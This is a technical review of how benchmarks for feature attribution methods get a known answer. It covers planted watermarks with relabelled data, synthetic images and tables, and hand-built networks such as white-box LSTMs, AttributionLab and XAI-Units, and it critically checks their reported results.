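Suppose an experimenter randomly labels 10,000 photographs 0 or 1 and stamps a small watermark on every photograph labelled 1. Nothing else in the pictures is related to the labels. A network that correctly classifies 99% of new photographs prepared the same way must be using the watermark. This is true for any architecture, and we can know it without understanding the network's weights.

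*xaitimesynth* describes a common assumption behind taking the known answer from the data: if the planted feature is all that separates the classes and the model is highly accurate, the model probably relies on that feature. This argument appeals mainly because it covers ordinary trained networks. A tester can keep the architectures, training methods and explanation software that people use in practice, and does not need a special model that may behave unlike any real one.

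How much a given accuracy proves depends on how well a model could do without the planted feature. Call that limit p*. A model with accuracy p must use the feature on at least a share

u = (p − p*) / (1 − p*)

of the inputs, because on the others it can't do better than p*. If p* is 0.5, an accuracy of 95% means the model uses the feature on at least 90% of inputs. If p* is 0.9, the same accuracy guarantees only 50%. This is a lower limit on use. A model may also respond to other parts of the input, as long as those responses rarely change its answer.

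### Altering real data so that one feature decides the label

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, built a known value of p* into real datasets. For a two-class task, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A classifier that sees only the original content then has an expected accuracy no higher than the larger of r and 1 − r. They then alter each input according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image with label 1. Any accuracy reliably above the limit must come from the alteration. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, since with r = 0.5 and 200 test images, a guessing classifier reaches 95% accuracy with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴.

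The relabelling step matters because without it a dataset can look suitable when it isn't. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier test in which the background perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird, and explanations were expected to highlight only the background. But a network trained on those pictures was also accurate when shown only the animals, so that expectation was unfounded.

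The answer key must also account for missing features. Suppose images in one class have a watermark at the top edge and images in the other have one at the bottom. A network can recognise the second class from the empty top edge, so a heatmap that highlights that edge can be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore include in the answer key every region that any of the alterations could have changed. They measure the share of total absolute attribution that falls inside these regions. For a near-perfect network with r = 0.5, the share should be close to 100%.

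Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, using five alterations: blurring, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise and a watermark. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. They then tested five explanation methods on these networks, including LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of the input, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. None consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP put 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a random heatmap.

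The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP was also better at finding conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, but people mainly need help with the artefacts they would overlook. As the networks became more accurate during training, they had to rely more on the alteration, but only SHAP's scores for watermarks rose consistently.

Zhou and colleagues also raised r in steps from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds themselves became informative again. The altered region then no longer has a single correct share of the credit, so they derived a minimum share from Shapley values. For a perfect classifier, this minimum is 1.5 − r, or 70% when r is 0.8. Most combinations of method and alteration did not follow this limit. But the derivation assumes that the network would be just as accurate with the altered region alone. At r = 1, the formula still gives the watermark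 at least half the credit, although a network could classify the birds perfectly without using the watermark. The results near r = 0.5 are therefore much stronger evidence than those near r = 1.

The same method works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. In two other versions, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. All the networks exceeded 97% accuracy. Each network had an attention layer, which assigns every word a weight in the network's summary of the review. People sometimes read these weights as an explanation. The table gives the averages and standard deviations over eleven training runs.

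| Informative articles | Their share of all words | Attention on them | Attention on uninformative articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 7.9% | 10.3% ± 2.4% | none present |
| First half only | 4.1% | 15.9% ± 25.7% | 5.9% ± 4.0% |
| Second half only | 3.8% | 12.0% ± 8.4% | 12.6% ± 9.3% |

In every version, at least three quarters of the attention went to non-article words, which carried no information about the label. This is possibly because these networks pass information along the sentence before the attention layer, so the state attached to a neighbouring word may already contain information about the article. Even so, the weights would be no more useful for finding out which words mattered.

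Rationale models, which select some of a review's words and classify the review from those words alone, did better. When all the articles were informative, the models selected articles almost perfectly, apart from one model at the lowest selection rate, which tended to pick the first few words of a review. When only half the articles were informative, the models still selected articles almost exclusively, but the model trained by reinforcement learning, in particular, missed some informative ones and included uninformative ones.

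In these tests, accuracy provides about as strong evidence as it can that the network uses the altered region, but it doesn't show that the network uses any particular pixel or word there. A single "the" is enough to classify a review, so a rationale that contains one article and misses ten others may describe the classifier fully. Zhou and colleagues treat including at least one informative article as necessary, and including all of them as desirable but not required.

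### Images that force a chosen rule

A watermark test involves only one decisive region. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) studied what happens when a network has to combine several regions. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects at random positions on a black background: a letter, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which makes twelve combinations.

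The experimenter chooses a rule and labels the images accordingly. Two of the seven rules are simple. In one, the label is 1 if the large box is present, and in the other, it depends only on the letter. The other five are complex. One requires both boxes, and four are conditional. In one of the conditional rules, for example, the label depends on the letter only if the large box is missing.

Kim and colleagues check the network on new images from each combination separately, which is more informative than overall accuracy. If two combinations differ only in the letter, and the network labels both correctly under a rule that does not depend on the letter, then the letter does not determine its answers for those combinations. The networks for the simple rules scored 100% on every combination. Those for the complex rules were slightly less accurate, scoring as low as 90% on one combination.

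The guarantee therefore covers the rule at the level of whole objects, for every combination that has a label. A conditional rule that depends on the letter gives no label when the letter is missing, so Kim and colleagues leave those images out of training, and the network's response to them is unknown. The check also does not show which pixels of an object the network uses, and the network might recognise a box from one corner.

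To score a heatmap, Kim and colleagues blur it and select as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the relevant object contains. They then require the intersection over union between the selected pixels and the object to exceed 0.5. For the large box, which has 100 pixels, at least 67 of the selected pixels must lie inside it. They consider this criterion lenient for such simple images. Because it ignores the attribution given to unselected pixels, they also measure the share of all attribution that falls on the relevant objects, again with a threshold of 0.5.

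They tested ten methods:

- plain gradients
- SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image
- DeConvNet
- guided backpropagation
- deep Taylor decomposition
- integrated gradients
- layer-wise relevance propagation
- DeepLIFT
- Grad-CAM
- DeepSHAP

With the simple rules, most of the methods passed on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and guided backpropagation put less than half their attribution on the relevant object. Even the better methods gave the relevant object a smaller share when the picture contained irrelevant objects.

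With the complex rules, none of the ten methods reached an average overlap of 0.5. On the more forgiving measure, attribution share, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT narrowly passed on average but failed badly on some combinations. Heatmaps from integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object in the image, so a user could not have used them to tell the seven rules apart. The methods also did worse on complex rules than on simple ones in two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16, and in networks trained to resist adversarial changes to the input.

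Part of this failure may come from the answer key. Under one rule, when the large box is present, the label is 1 with the small box and 0 without it. When the large box is missing, the label depends on the letter (A gives 0, B gives 1). An image with the large box, no small box and the letter B therefore has the label 0. Changing the letter would not change the label, so the correct explanation in the key highlights only the large box. Of the 15 methods and variants that Kim and colleagues examined, 13 did worst on this combination, and most of them focused on the letter.

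Exact Shapley values would also be nonzero for the letter. Suppose the network's score for label 1 is 0.5 on a blank image, which has no label under this rule. The letter alone raises the score to 1, while the large box lowers it to 0, with or without the letter. The letter adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The box changes the score by −0.5 or −1, so its Shapley value is −0.75. A method that correctly computed these values would give the letter a quarter of the total attribution, ignoring sign, and this would count as an error under the answer key. However, the letter's Shapley value can't exceed the box's in size, whatever the blank image's score, so this does not justify the results of the methods that focused on the letter.

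Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, keeping the objects and rules the same, and scores fell further. Each method's attribution share was far below 0.5 in its worst combination, even with the simple rules. The complex rules again gave lower scores than the simple ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that results on their synthetic images are roughly an optimistic upper limit for performance on realistic ones.

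The black background may have favoured some methods. A black pixel has the value zero, so any method that multiplies by the input gives it a score of zero, as do integrated gradients with a black baseline. A clean background from these methods therefore doesn't show that they identified it as irrelevant. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and guided backpropagation, the four that did poorly with simple rules, don't multiply by the input. The advantage disappears on a photograph. The large box covers only 100 of 4,096 pixels, so if the other pixels score on average just 2.5% as much as those in the box, half of the attribution falls outside it. Some of the drop therefore comes from small scores adding up over thousands of pixels, and a person looking at the heatmap might still see the box clearly.

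### Tables drawn from a known distribution

In tabular data, the difficulty is often correlation between features rather than clutter. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) released XAI-Bench in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. The library generates features from distributions with known formulas, computes labels from those features and lets the user train an ordinary model on the result. Because the distribution is known, the user can calculate the model's average output given only the values of a subset S of the features. Shapley values are computed from these averages, written v(S).

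Real data rarely allows this, because estimating the true average requires many records that share the known values and differ in the rest. If a table has 5,000 rows and each feature is divided into ten ranges, fixing five features already gives 100,000 possible combinations, so most contain no rows. A table with eleven features has 2,048 subsets of features for every prediction, and the estimate will be poor for many of them. Synthetic data removes the need to estimate, although the exact calculation is still slow when a table has many features.

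The simplest distribution in XAI-Bench is the multivariate normal. If two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the expected value of one given the other is ρ times the known value. Take the function 3·x₁ + x₂ with ρ = 0.5 at the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, where the output is 5. With neither feature known, the average output is 0. Knowing only x₁ gives 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, because x₂ is then expected to be 0.5. Knowing only x₂ gives 3·1 + 2 = 5, because x₁ is expected to be 1. The Shapley values are

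φ₁ = ½ · [(3.5 − 0) + (5 − 5)] = 1.75

φ₂ = ½ · [(5 − 0) + (5 − 3.5)] = 3.25

If absent features are instead filled in without regard to the known ones, the values are 3 and 2, and the ranking reverses. XAI-Bench can compute both sets of values exactly.

XAI-Bench computes these values from the trained model's outputs, so they are valid even if the model is inaccurate. If the model has learned a poor rule, the Shapley values are mathematically guaranteed to describe that rule. But conditional Shapley values can be nonzero for a feature that the model ignores, because they depend on the data as well as the model.

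In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on features with ρ = 0.5 and a nonlinear label rule. They correlated each method's scores with the true Shapley values and computed monotonicity, a measure based on adding the features one at a time in order of their scores.

| Method | Correlation with true Shapley values | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.54 |
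| LIME | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| BreakDown | −0.13 | 0.56 |

SHAPR adapts SHAP to dependent features, while ordinary SHAP assumes that features are independent. SHAPR therefore leads partly because it treats absent features the same way the known answer does. BreakDown, which selects features greedily by their effect on the output, came last when compared with the Shapley values but first on monotonicity. The monotonicity ranking deserves little weight, because that measure hardly separates any method from random scores.

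A separate measure compares each feature's score with the effect of removing that feature alone. Most methods did worse on this measure as the correlation between features rose. On a linear dataset, most scored above 0.9 when the features were independent. LIME lost up to about 90% of its performance when the correlation (ρ) reached 0.99.

Liu and colleagues also imitated real tables. For a dataset of wines, they copied the correlations between eleven chemical features, generated new normally distributed features with the same correlations, and assigned quality ratings from the most similar real wines. SHAPR again came closest to the true Shapley values, with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for SHAP. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between synthetic and real data almost certainly remains.

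Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) object in *OpenXAI* that a model trained on data like XAI-Bench's may not follow the rule that generated the labels, since it can be accurate while using correlated features instead. This is a serious objection to treating the label rule as the known answer, but it does not affect Shapley values computed from the model's own outputs.

Agarwal and colleagues instead propose a generator that places the data in well-separated clusters. Within each cluster the features are independent, and a randomly chosen mask determines which of them influence the label. They state a theorem that any accurate model trained on this data will follow the mask. But the features are independent only within a cluster. Different clusters have different masks, so an accurate model must also identify a point's cluster, and any feature whose average differs between clusters can help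 with that, even one outside the mask. A small change to a feature like that leaves the cluster the same, so the mask stays correct. Replacing the feature with a distant baseline may change the cluster, and an occlusion method could then reasonably give it a nonzero score.

The theorem also doesn't establish how accurate a model must be. *T-Explainer* (2024) uses this generator to test an explanation method, reasoning that the more accurate a model is, the more safely one can assume that it followed the designed rule. Its two models reached 96% and 97.5% accuracy on a dataset with four features, but only 83.5% each on one with twenty.

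An accuracy like 83.5% is hard to interpret without knowing the maximum that label noise allows. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports a similar figure, 85.1%, for one of its synthetic datasets but attributes the shortfall to label noise, which would mean the model had learned about as much as it could. It tests explanations only on correctly classified examples, which excludes the model's clearest failures. It still takes the known answer from the function that generated the data rather than from the trained network.

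### Current uses

The accuracy argument is still common. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* applies it to class activation maps, the family of coarse heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM. The six classes in its dataset are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position and lie on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same set of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not appear in training. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy, so the paper concludes that one can "reasonably assume" that they base their decisions on the shapes.

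The assumption is well supported. A network using only the background would be right on one image in six, so by the formula above the networks must use the shape on nearly 99% of images. It is less certain exactly which pixels the known answer should include. Recognising an empty circle requires seeing that its inside is not filled, so a heatmap that highlights the inside shows relevant evidence, but it scores lower if the mask covers only the line.

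The paper uses the masks to choose between evaluation measures that don't need a known answer. It scores ten explanation methods by how closely their heatmaps match the masks, then checks which measures agree with these scores. Average Drop, a popular measure of how much confidence the network loses when only the highlighted parts stay visible, agreed least. This is unsurprising, since a heatmap that highlights the entire image gets a perfect Average Drop score. A composite measure proposed in the paper agreed best. Any bias in the masks would carry over into this ranking, so it helps that the paper repeats the comparison on a second dataset with a different kind of answer key, where Average Drop again came last.

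The guarantee is much weaker in *IMEX* (Massi, 2026), which uses three invented tables of business data: shop purchases, online purchases and petrol stations. For each quantity to be predicted, a table of zeros and ones records which other columns the generating rules connect to it. Massi trains XGBoost, a standard tree-based model, and scores each feature by how much removing it changes the prediction, as a share of the total over all features. A feature counts as important if it gets at least 1.2 times an equal share. Massi then uses F1 to compare the resulting lists with the table of true connections, and does the same for INVASE, a neural method that selects features for each example.

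The model explains between 56% and 99.99% of the variation, depending on the target, and even a high figure does not show that it uses all the connected features. For example, the rules connect spending on promotions to household size, number of purchases and total spending, and the model explains 96% of the variation in this target. But promotional spending has a correlation of 0.98 with household size, so household size alone could explain 96% in a simple linear model. If XGBoost used only household size, a perfectly accurate explanation would identify one of the three connections and get an F1 of 0.5. The model could also use time per purchase in place of total spending, because the two have a correlation of 0.94, but the table marks time per purchase as unconnected. Massi's results on this target therefore can't show whether a mismatch with the table comes from an error in the explanation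 or from the features the model used.

Information about the class can also leak into parts of the data that the designer considers irrelevant. *xaitimesynth* warns about this, mentioning systematic differences in signal statistics between classes, and its own example may contain such a leak. Each series has 100 points of noise. One class gets a bump 30 points long, the other gets an oscillation of the same length, and the software then standardises the data. If it standardises each series separately and the bump averages 1.5 over its window, the bump raises the series mean by 0.45, and subtracting that mean lowers the other 70 points by 0.45. The oscillation averages zero, so it does not shift them. A network could then identify the class from the level of the points outside the window, which the answer key marks as irrelevant.

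A tester can look for leaks by deleting the planted feature from the finished data and training a new network on the rest. If this network beats chance, accuracy on the full data no longer proves that a model uses the planted feature. The check takes only one extra training run and would reveal the problem with the dogs and birds. It cannot find features that help only in combination with the planted one, such as a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the label but improves predictions by cancelling noise.

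Miró-Nicolau and colleagues still use designed data but don't rely on the model's accuracy. They change one component of an input and record how much the trained model's output changes. For images, the components are the parts of a cartoon bird, such as its beak or wings, and the training data includes birds with missing parts so that the altered pictures resemble ones the model was trained on. One of their models, which classifies birds from outlines converted into time series, has an F1 of only 0.63. That is far too low for an argument from accuracy, but the recorded changes still show what the model does.

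They compared nine methods this way, though not all on every type of data. None came close to the answer key on images or time series. On tabular data the plain gradient was nearly perfect, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, while integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and an implementation of SHAP scored between 0.56 and 0.64. Most of this gap comes from how the tabular key defines importance. Each feature takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and its true importance is the change in output when it falls by one step, which is almost exactly the gradient multiplied by 0.01. The other four methods measure contributions relative to a more distant reference, so their lower scores do not show that they misdescribe the model.

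## The view that only a hand-built model supplies the known answer

Suppose a table has two identical columns, x₁ and x₂, and the label equals their shared value. The models x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 3x₁ − 2x₂ all predict the label perfectly. In a row where both columns are 1, the two features contribute (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (3, −2), respectively. A tester who knows everything about the data and sees that a trained model is perfectly accurate still can't tell which of these answers is correct for that model.

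Models that use different features can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *AttributionLab* uses it as an objection to scoring explanations against designed data, because a model may use only some of the features that the design makes informative. Relabelling photographs so that only a watermark is informative removes competing clues elsewhere in the picture, but a model could still rely on any of several clues within the watermark.

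The paper demonstrates the effect with a dataset of two images. One shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The other shows a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. A network trained on these images classified both correctly. It also did so with only the edge objects, but with only the centre objects it got one right, which is chance. *AttributionLab* concludes that the network completely ignored the centre. Two answers can't quite show that, since the centre might change the network's score without changing its decision. But the network clearly didn't need the centre, and an answer key that gave both objects equal credit would have been wrong.

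The proposed remedy is to set the weights by hand instead of training them. In the duplicated-column example, the tester writes a model that returns x₁, so x₂ has no influence on the output.

### Counters and automata inside an LSTM

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four networks this way. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a memory c:

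c(new) = f · c(old) + i · g

Here g is the new information. The gates f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, set how much of the old memory stays and how much of g enters. A third gate controls how much of tanh(c) reaches the output.

The simplest network checks whether a string contains more a's than b's. Hao fixes every gate at σ(50), which is practically 1, so the memory keeps its value from one letter to the next. Each letter adds a value g to the memory, which is tanh(u) for an a and −tanh(u) for a b. With u = 0.5, each a adds 0.46 and each b subtracts 0.46, so the memory tracks the difference between the two counts. After "aab" it stands at 0.46. The score for "more a's" is then tanh(0.46) = 0.43, which is higher than the fixed score of 0.22 for the other answer. After "ab" the memory is back at zero, so the network gives the other answer.

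In a second task, the network must decide whether a string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with other letters in between. Hao solved it with two networks. One has seven counters, four for the letters seen so far and three for the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair. The other imitates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. Its memory holds only the current state and the latest letter, and the forget gate clears it at every step. The two networks give the same answer for every string, so they are a Rashomon pair whose workings we know.

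To compare explanations, Hao repeatedly removed the letter with the highest score until no pair was left. Removing a letter always leaves a valid string, so this test avoids the unfamiliar inputs that cause problems for deletion tests on images. The table shows the share of each string removed, averaged over 100 strings, where lower is better.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
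| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Plain gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients came close to the optimum on one network and did about as badly as random guessing on the other. A user who knew only the networks' answers could not tell which case applied.

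Hao concludes that all five methods fail somewhere, but some of the failures come from how the test scores them. The answer key gives a nonzero score to every letter that belongs to a pair. In "aacb", either a can form the pair with b, so removing only one of them changes nothing and occlusion gives both a score of zero. The same thing happens in the bandit when both conditions fail. In the counting task, each position in the string has one input slot for a and one for b, with equal and opposite gradients. Hao adds the two, so the plain gradient gives every letter a score of zero.

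The parameter m controls how saturated the gates are. If m is small, the counter leaks a little and never returns exactly to zero. If m is large, it returns to zero after a balanced beginning such as "aabb". When another b then takes the counter to −0.46, relevance propagation divides the credit between the old memory and that b. The old memory contributed nothing, so that b gets all the credit and the first four letters get none. Hao tested 1,000 random strings with balanced beginnings and recorded how often relevance propagation gave those beginnings no credit.

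| m | Gate value | Accuracy | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 0.999 | 100% | 22.0% |
| 8 | 1.000 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 1.000 | 100% | 99.8% |

From m = 7 upwards, accuracy stays at 100%, but the share of blanks rises from 22% to nearly 100%. The blanks follow from the method's proportional sharing of credit, though Hao describes them as a numerical problem.

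The gradient methods similarly depend on u, which sets the size of the counter's steps. In the seven-counter network, gradient times input produced blank heatmaps at u = 8, while integrated gradients still produced scores at u = 64. But the integrated gradients heatmaps differed between u = 8, 16 and 64, although the counter's steps differ by less than 0.001 between these settings. Hao takes this as a practical failure of implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. However, the networks nearly agree only on whole letters, and integrated gradients also evaluates them on fractions of letters. At a twentieth of a letter, a simple counter moves by tanh(0.4) = 0.38 if u = 8 and by tanh(3.2) = 0.997 if u = 64.

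The fourth network predicts the next closing bracket from a stored list of open brackets. Saturation made every gradient-based score zero, but relevance propagation highlighted the matching bracket whenever there was one.

### Networks that count colours and combine patterns

*AttributionLab* applies the same idea to images, designing the network and the data together. Each image contains several patches of different colours on a dark grey background. The network has to identify the patch colour that covers the most pixels.

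The hand-built model's first layers recognise exact colours by arithmetic. To check whether a whole number equals 5, one unit outputs 1 if the number is above 4, another outputs 1 if it is above 5, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. It runs this check on a pixel's red, green and blue values, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and replaces a negative result with zero. The final result is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities. Every patch pixel therefore matters, because pixels in the target colour raise that colour's probability and pixels in other colours lower it.

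A method passes if its F1 score against this known answer is at least 0.5.

| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | if the sign of the scores is ignored | on positive or negative pixels separately |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | with the true background as baseline | with a black baseline |
| LIME | with regions from two segmentation programs, SAM and Quickshift | with regions from a third, Felzenszwalb |
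| Grad-CAM, IBA, ExPerturb | on positive pixels, with a blurred answer key | negative pixels not tested |

IBA and ExPerturb both search for the parts of an image that a network needs, IBA by masking the network's internal activity and ExPerturb by masking the image itself.

The result for integrated gradients is weaker evidence than it looks. When the baseline matches the background, every background pixel is guaranteed a score of zero, as with SMERF's black backgrounds. Because the background is the only irrelevant part of these images, the method is guaranteed perfect precision if signs are ignored. *AttributionLab* recommends more research on finding correct baselines, but an ordinary photograph has no single background colour that could serve as one.

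The hand-built network also lets researchers switch unpredictable behaviour on and off. By default it ignores unfamiliar colours, whereas a trained network may react to them strangely. *AttributionLab* imitates this by adding channels that respond to any colour outside the designed set and feed into the counting layers through random connections. The paper then ranks the explanation methods by insertion, by deletion and by Sensitivity-N, which removes random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with the total attribution score of those pixels. The table shows how well each ranking correlates with the ranking from the known answer.

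| Test | Unfamiliar colours ignored | Unfamiliar colours disturb the output |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar colours made all three tests less reliable, especially insertion. This fits the finding of Picard and colleagues that insertion scores come mainly from images very unlike those the model was trained on. But insertion did poorly even without the unfamiliar colours, so strange inputs are not its only problem.

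In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built an image classifier out of logical rules. Each unit's output stays between 0 and 1. A unit computes "A and B" as A + B − 1, "A or B" as A + B, and "not A" as 1 − A. Early layers combine these units to recognise small patterns, and later layers define classes by where a pattern appears, for example "at position 1 or position 2, but not both".

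Brandt and colleagues compute the expected scores by tracing influence back from the output. "And" and "not" pass their full influence to each input, while "or" divides it among the active ones. At each pixel, they multiply the influence by the weight and the pixel's value. A row with values ½, 1, ½ and weights 1, 0, −1 should therefore score ½, 0, −½, which equals gradient times input for that row. As this match would suggest, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best among the fourteen methods, scoring 0.94 and 0.90 out of 1. SmoothGrad scored 0.67 and LIME 0.41.

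Their finding about absent features depends less on this formula. One class requires a pattern to be absent from four positions, and no method fully showed that its absence was the reason for the classification. For the "but not both" class, DeconvNet highlighted the position where the pattern was missing, but only because that position also appears in the "or" part of the rule. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027) adds a hand-designed vision transformer and again reports that methods do not explain classifications based on an absent feature. It also reports that methods highlight every copy of a pattern when only some copies affect the output.

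### Unit tests for explanations

Software developers write unit tests, small checks that each exercise one behaviour of a program. Lee and colleagues do the same for explanations. Each of their tabular units pairs a data generator with a hand-built network that makes no errors on the data. In the interaction unit, a yes-or-no feature c changes the weight of a continuous feature x. For example, salary might affect a credit score differently for older and younger clients. The documentation of XAI-Units gives a general form that, for one pair of features, amounts to

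f(x, c) = w(c) · x + b · c

Suppose the weight w is 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1, and b is 1. At x = 2 and c = 1 the output is 3 · 2 + 1 = 7. Lee and colleagues obtain the expected scores by setting x to zero first and c second:

score of x = f(2, 1) − f(0, 1) = 7 − 1 = 6

score of c = f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1 − 0 = 1

Setting c to zero first would be just as reasonable, and it gives very different scores.

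| Definition | Score of x | Score of c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected scores (x first) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Reverse order (c first) | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Shapley value (average of both orders) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 5 | 11 |

A program that computed Shapley values perfectly would therefore lose points on this unit. In the cancellation unit, Lee and colleagues reverse the order and remove c first.

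That unit represents conflicts between features. For example, a normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. If x alone would add 2 to the output and c cancels it, the output is 0. The expected scores are 2 for x and −2 for c. The Shapley values are 1 and −1. The gradient methods give both features 0 because the conflict switches off the hidden units that the gradient would have to pass through. All three sets of scores correctly sum to 0, but only the gradient scores fail to show the conflict.

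The next table compares the hand-built networks with ordinary networks trained on the same data. Each figure is the mean squared error against the expected scores, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained | Cancellation, hand-built | Cancellation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
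| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.253 |

Much of this error follows from the definitions. By default, XAI-Units' *datagenerator.conflicting* draws normally distributed features, takes weights between −1 and 1 and cancels each feature with probability 0.5. If the weights are uniform over that range, scoring every cancelled pair as zero gives a mean squared error of about 0.17, close to the 0.175 in the table. Exact Shapley values are off by half as much, so their squared error is a quarter as large, or about 0.044. Most of the 0.055 for Shapley value sampling therefore comes from the difference in definition rather than from poor estimates.

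The perfect scores on the interaction unit also depend on how the hand-built network handles values of c between 0 and 1, which never occur in the data. A network that used the weight 1 + 2c would give identical outputs for every input in the data. But in the example above, integrated gradients would then give 4 and 3 instead of 6 and 1, and gradient times input would give 6 and 5. Trained networks may well interpolate in a similar way, which would help explain why the gradient methods no longer led on the trained networks. The errors vary too much between runs to rank the methods confidently on those networks.

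*CAFE* (2023) reports the same result on a small network that checks whether two inputs agree. Gradient times input, relevance propagation, integrated gradients and two versions of DeepLIFT all gave both inputs a score of zero. The paper's own method, which tracks positive and negative influences separately, gave each input both a +1 and a −1.

Two further units test abrupt changes. In the first, the output changes by a multiplier when a feature is zero, as a predicted risk might when a patient's heart rate is zero. Lee and colleagues argue that such a feature should get a nonzero score. But their formula compares the outputs before and after setting the feature to zero, so a feature that is already zero always gets an expected score of zero, and the unit doesn't test the case that motivated it. It does reveal a flaw in gradient times input, which had an error of 11.9 on the hand-built networks,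 while DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and both Shapley methods had none.

The second unit's gradient changes suddenly at some points, as the gradient of ReLU(x − 100) does at x = 100. This unit has no expected scores. Lee and colleagues instead measure how much an explanation changes when the input moves slightly. Lower is better, so an explanation that never changed would get a perfect score. Gradient times input scored 1.9 on the hand-built networks and 97 on the trained ones. Shapley value sampling stayed at about 1 or below on both.

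The clearest success of these tests was finding a software error. In another unit, some features add the same amount to every class's score and so cannot affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features attributions of zero, but the version in Captum, a widely used software library, gave them large ones. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the probabilities instead of to the class scores that enter the softmax. After they corrected it, DeepLIFT's error on this unit fell from 62.9 to zero. On an ordinary trained network, a tester could easily have attributed the problem to the network instead of the software.

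### Measuring a trained model instead

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues answer the Rashomon objection without setting any weights by hand. They get the known answer by altering parts of the input and measuring the trained model's response, so it describes whichever of the equally accurate models training produces.

Like occlusion, the measurement can miss features that substitute for each other. If a model takes the larger of two duplicated features, lowering either one leaves the output unchanged, so both get an importance of zero. Similarly, a bird classifier that could recognise a species from either its beak or its wings would appear to use neither. If a model instead averages the duplicated features, each gets half the importance.

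Explanations can also be compared with a known answer in different ways, and the choice of measure can change which method ranks best. On the bird silhouettes, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had the highest similarity to the measured importance (0.38 out of 1) and LIME the lowest (0.29). On a version of the area under the ROC curve, LIME came first with 0.93, while integrated gradients scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME first divides the picture into regions, which separates the bird from the background, but doesn't credit the right parts of the bird.

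### Do hand-set weights resemble trained ones?

The main objection to hand-built models is that training might never produce anything like them. A detector that responds to one exact shade and ignores similar ones is unusual in a neural network, as is a memory whose gates never leak. *AttributionLab* concedes that its model does not fully resemble a trained one, and Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up realism to get a known answer.

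*AttributionLab* responds partly by pointing to the size and structure of its networks. One has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small standard image network, and some of its counting layers use irregular weights. This shows the network is not trivially small, but a network of ordinary size can still compute in an unusual way. The paper also shows that heatmaps change with the baseline when VGG16, a trained network, is applied to photographs. Those examples have no known answer, so they can illustrate the problem but can't be used to measure it.

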